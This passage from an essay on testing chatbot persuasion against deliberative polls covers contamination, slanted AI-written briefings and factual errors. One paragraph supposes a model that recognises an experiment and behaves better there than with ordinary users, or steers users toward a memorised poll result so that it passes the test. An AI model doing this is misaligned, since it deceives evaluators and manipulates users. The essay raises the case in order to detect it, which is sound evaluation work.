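The deliberated average is useful as a standard only if the chatbot didn't help produce it. If the chatbot is popular, many people in the travel arms will already have asked it about the charge at home. Suppose half of them have, with the same effect as in the experiment, and that a second conversation adds nothing. The arm with no deliberation would then average 5.75 instead of 5.0, and the arm with deliberation 5.7 instead of 5.6. Deliberation would appear to lower support slightly, so the chatbot would fail the direction criterion even though its behaviour was the same. If everyone had already used it, all its measured effects would be zero.

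To spot this, the evaluator can ask in the first survey about earlier chatbot use and in the last about outside help. Li and colleagues asked whether people had looked anything up during the study, including with another AI. More of the chatbot group said yes, partly because the chatbot suggested searches when people asked it for facts. The evaluator can also check whether false or unusual claims that the chatbot tends to make turn up in the discussions of people who supposedly never discussed the charge with it.

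The best protection is to test a model before its release, on a question where earlier models have had little chance to influence people's views. Holding the deliberative poll in person with phones put away would also help. An evaluator could instead use a poll from before people had chatbots, as Hewitt and colleagues partly did, but the facts may have changed since.

AI can also influence the deliberation through the briefing. If the organizers draft the briefing with the same model as the chatbot, or with one that has similar leanings, both may leave out the same argument. The chatbot and the briefing would then shift people's opinions in the same direction, and the chatbot would appear to match informed opinion. The evaluator can check for this by giving half of the deliberating groups a briefing that people on opposing sides wrote without AI. If the chatbot meets the direction criterion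 only when compared with the groups that read the AI-written briefing, the agreement probably comes from a shared slant. Software that suggests arguments during the discussion, or an AI mediator that writes the group's statements, needs the same check.

A model that can predict the test is a more difficult case. Its training data may include the result of a published poll, such as the Korean one that Jang and colleagues simulated, and it could meet the direction criterion by steering users towards that result. It could also raise its survival score by telling users which objections they were about to hear and why to dismiss them. If it recognized an experiment by its wording, it might behave better there than with ordinary users.

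An evaluator should suspect this if a model does better on published polls than on unpublished ones, or if its test conversations are noticeably more balanced than its everyday conversations about the same issue. She can reduce the risk by holding the deliberation after the developer finishes training the model, keeping the results secret until the chatbot conversations end, and letting participants start those conversations in their own words. These steps would not stop a model from guessing a predictable result, so she should also read the transcripts for manipulation.

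### Questions that suit the test badly

Some beliefs have no organized defenders or opponents, so nobody has a strong reason to complain if the briefing leaves out an argument. For example, a chatbot might persuade many people that they don't need to tell a grieving friend that AI helped write a condolence letter. In a poll on that question, the organizers might notice a missing argument if small groups kept raising points that the briefing lacked, or if two teams wrote very different briefings. They could interview people who have received such letters and pay someone to build the best case for each side. If two careful briefings still led to different average opinions, the evaluator would have to compare the chatbot's effect with the range between them.

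Evidence can settle factual questions without a vote or a discussion. If the chatbot misstated the daily cost of the charge, the evaluator should look up the correct figure instead of relying on deliberation, which can lead people to abandon a correct answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar developments in science and technology. When individuals read a debate between two AI systems on opposite sides, their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. The researchers also studied panels that deliberated, with people and language models judging which answer was right. When the judges on a panel were alike, those in the minority who started with the right answer gave it up more often than those who started with the wrong answer corrected it. Diverse panels showed the reverse.

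People are also bad at noticing when a chatbot gets its facts wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that it had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Deliberators who have talked to a chatbot may therefore unknowingly repeat its mistakes.

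Most beliefs about policy mix facts with values, so the evaluator should separate the two before the experiment. She can check the daily cost and the traffic figures against evidence, and ask the deliberating groups whether less traffic is worth the loss to people on low pay. If the average answer after deliberation changes once the organizers correct a factual error, that is a warning sign, and they should correct the error in every deliberating group and ask the question again.

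### From the average to one resident

Even a perfect four-arm experiment gives only averages, which don't show whether the chatbot misled a particular person. Suppose the man from the first section now rates the charge 8 after talking to the chatbot, 2.4 points above the deliberated average of 5.6. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.8, about one in five people who deliberated without the chatbot would also rate the charge 8 or higher, and he could easily be one of them.

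The evaluator can see how serious this problem is from the spread of final ratings among people who began where he did. If nearly all of those who started at 3 ended between 4 and 6 after deliberating, his 8 would be suspicious. If they ended anywhere from 1 to 9, the experiment would provide very little evidence about him. Larger samples would give a more accurate estimate of that spread but wouldn't narrow it.

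A better way to find out what he would think on reflection is to let him deliberate. He could read the briefing, question an expert who opposes the charge, and discuss it with people who have never used the chatbot. If he still rated it 8, he would have a view he could defend against the opposing case. He can't undo his conversation with the chatbot, though, so this wouldn't directly show what he would have thought without it.

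The survival criterion helps here. If the experiment found that people like him held much the same views on average after deliberating, whether or not they had used the chatbot, the earlier conversation probably has little influence on his final answer. This is only probable, because the averages could match even if the chatbot had permanently changed some people's views in opposite directions. If much of the chatbot's effect survived, his answer after deliberating would be harder to interpret. The evaluator would have to ask him for his reasons and check whether any rest on something false that the chatbot told him.
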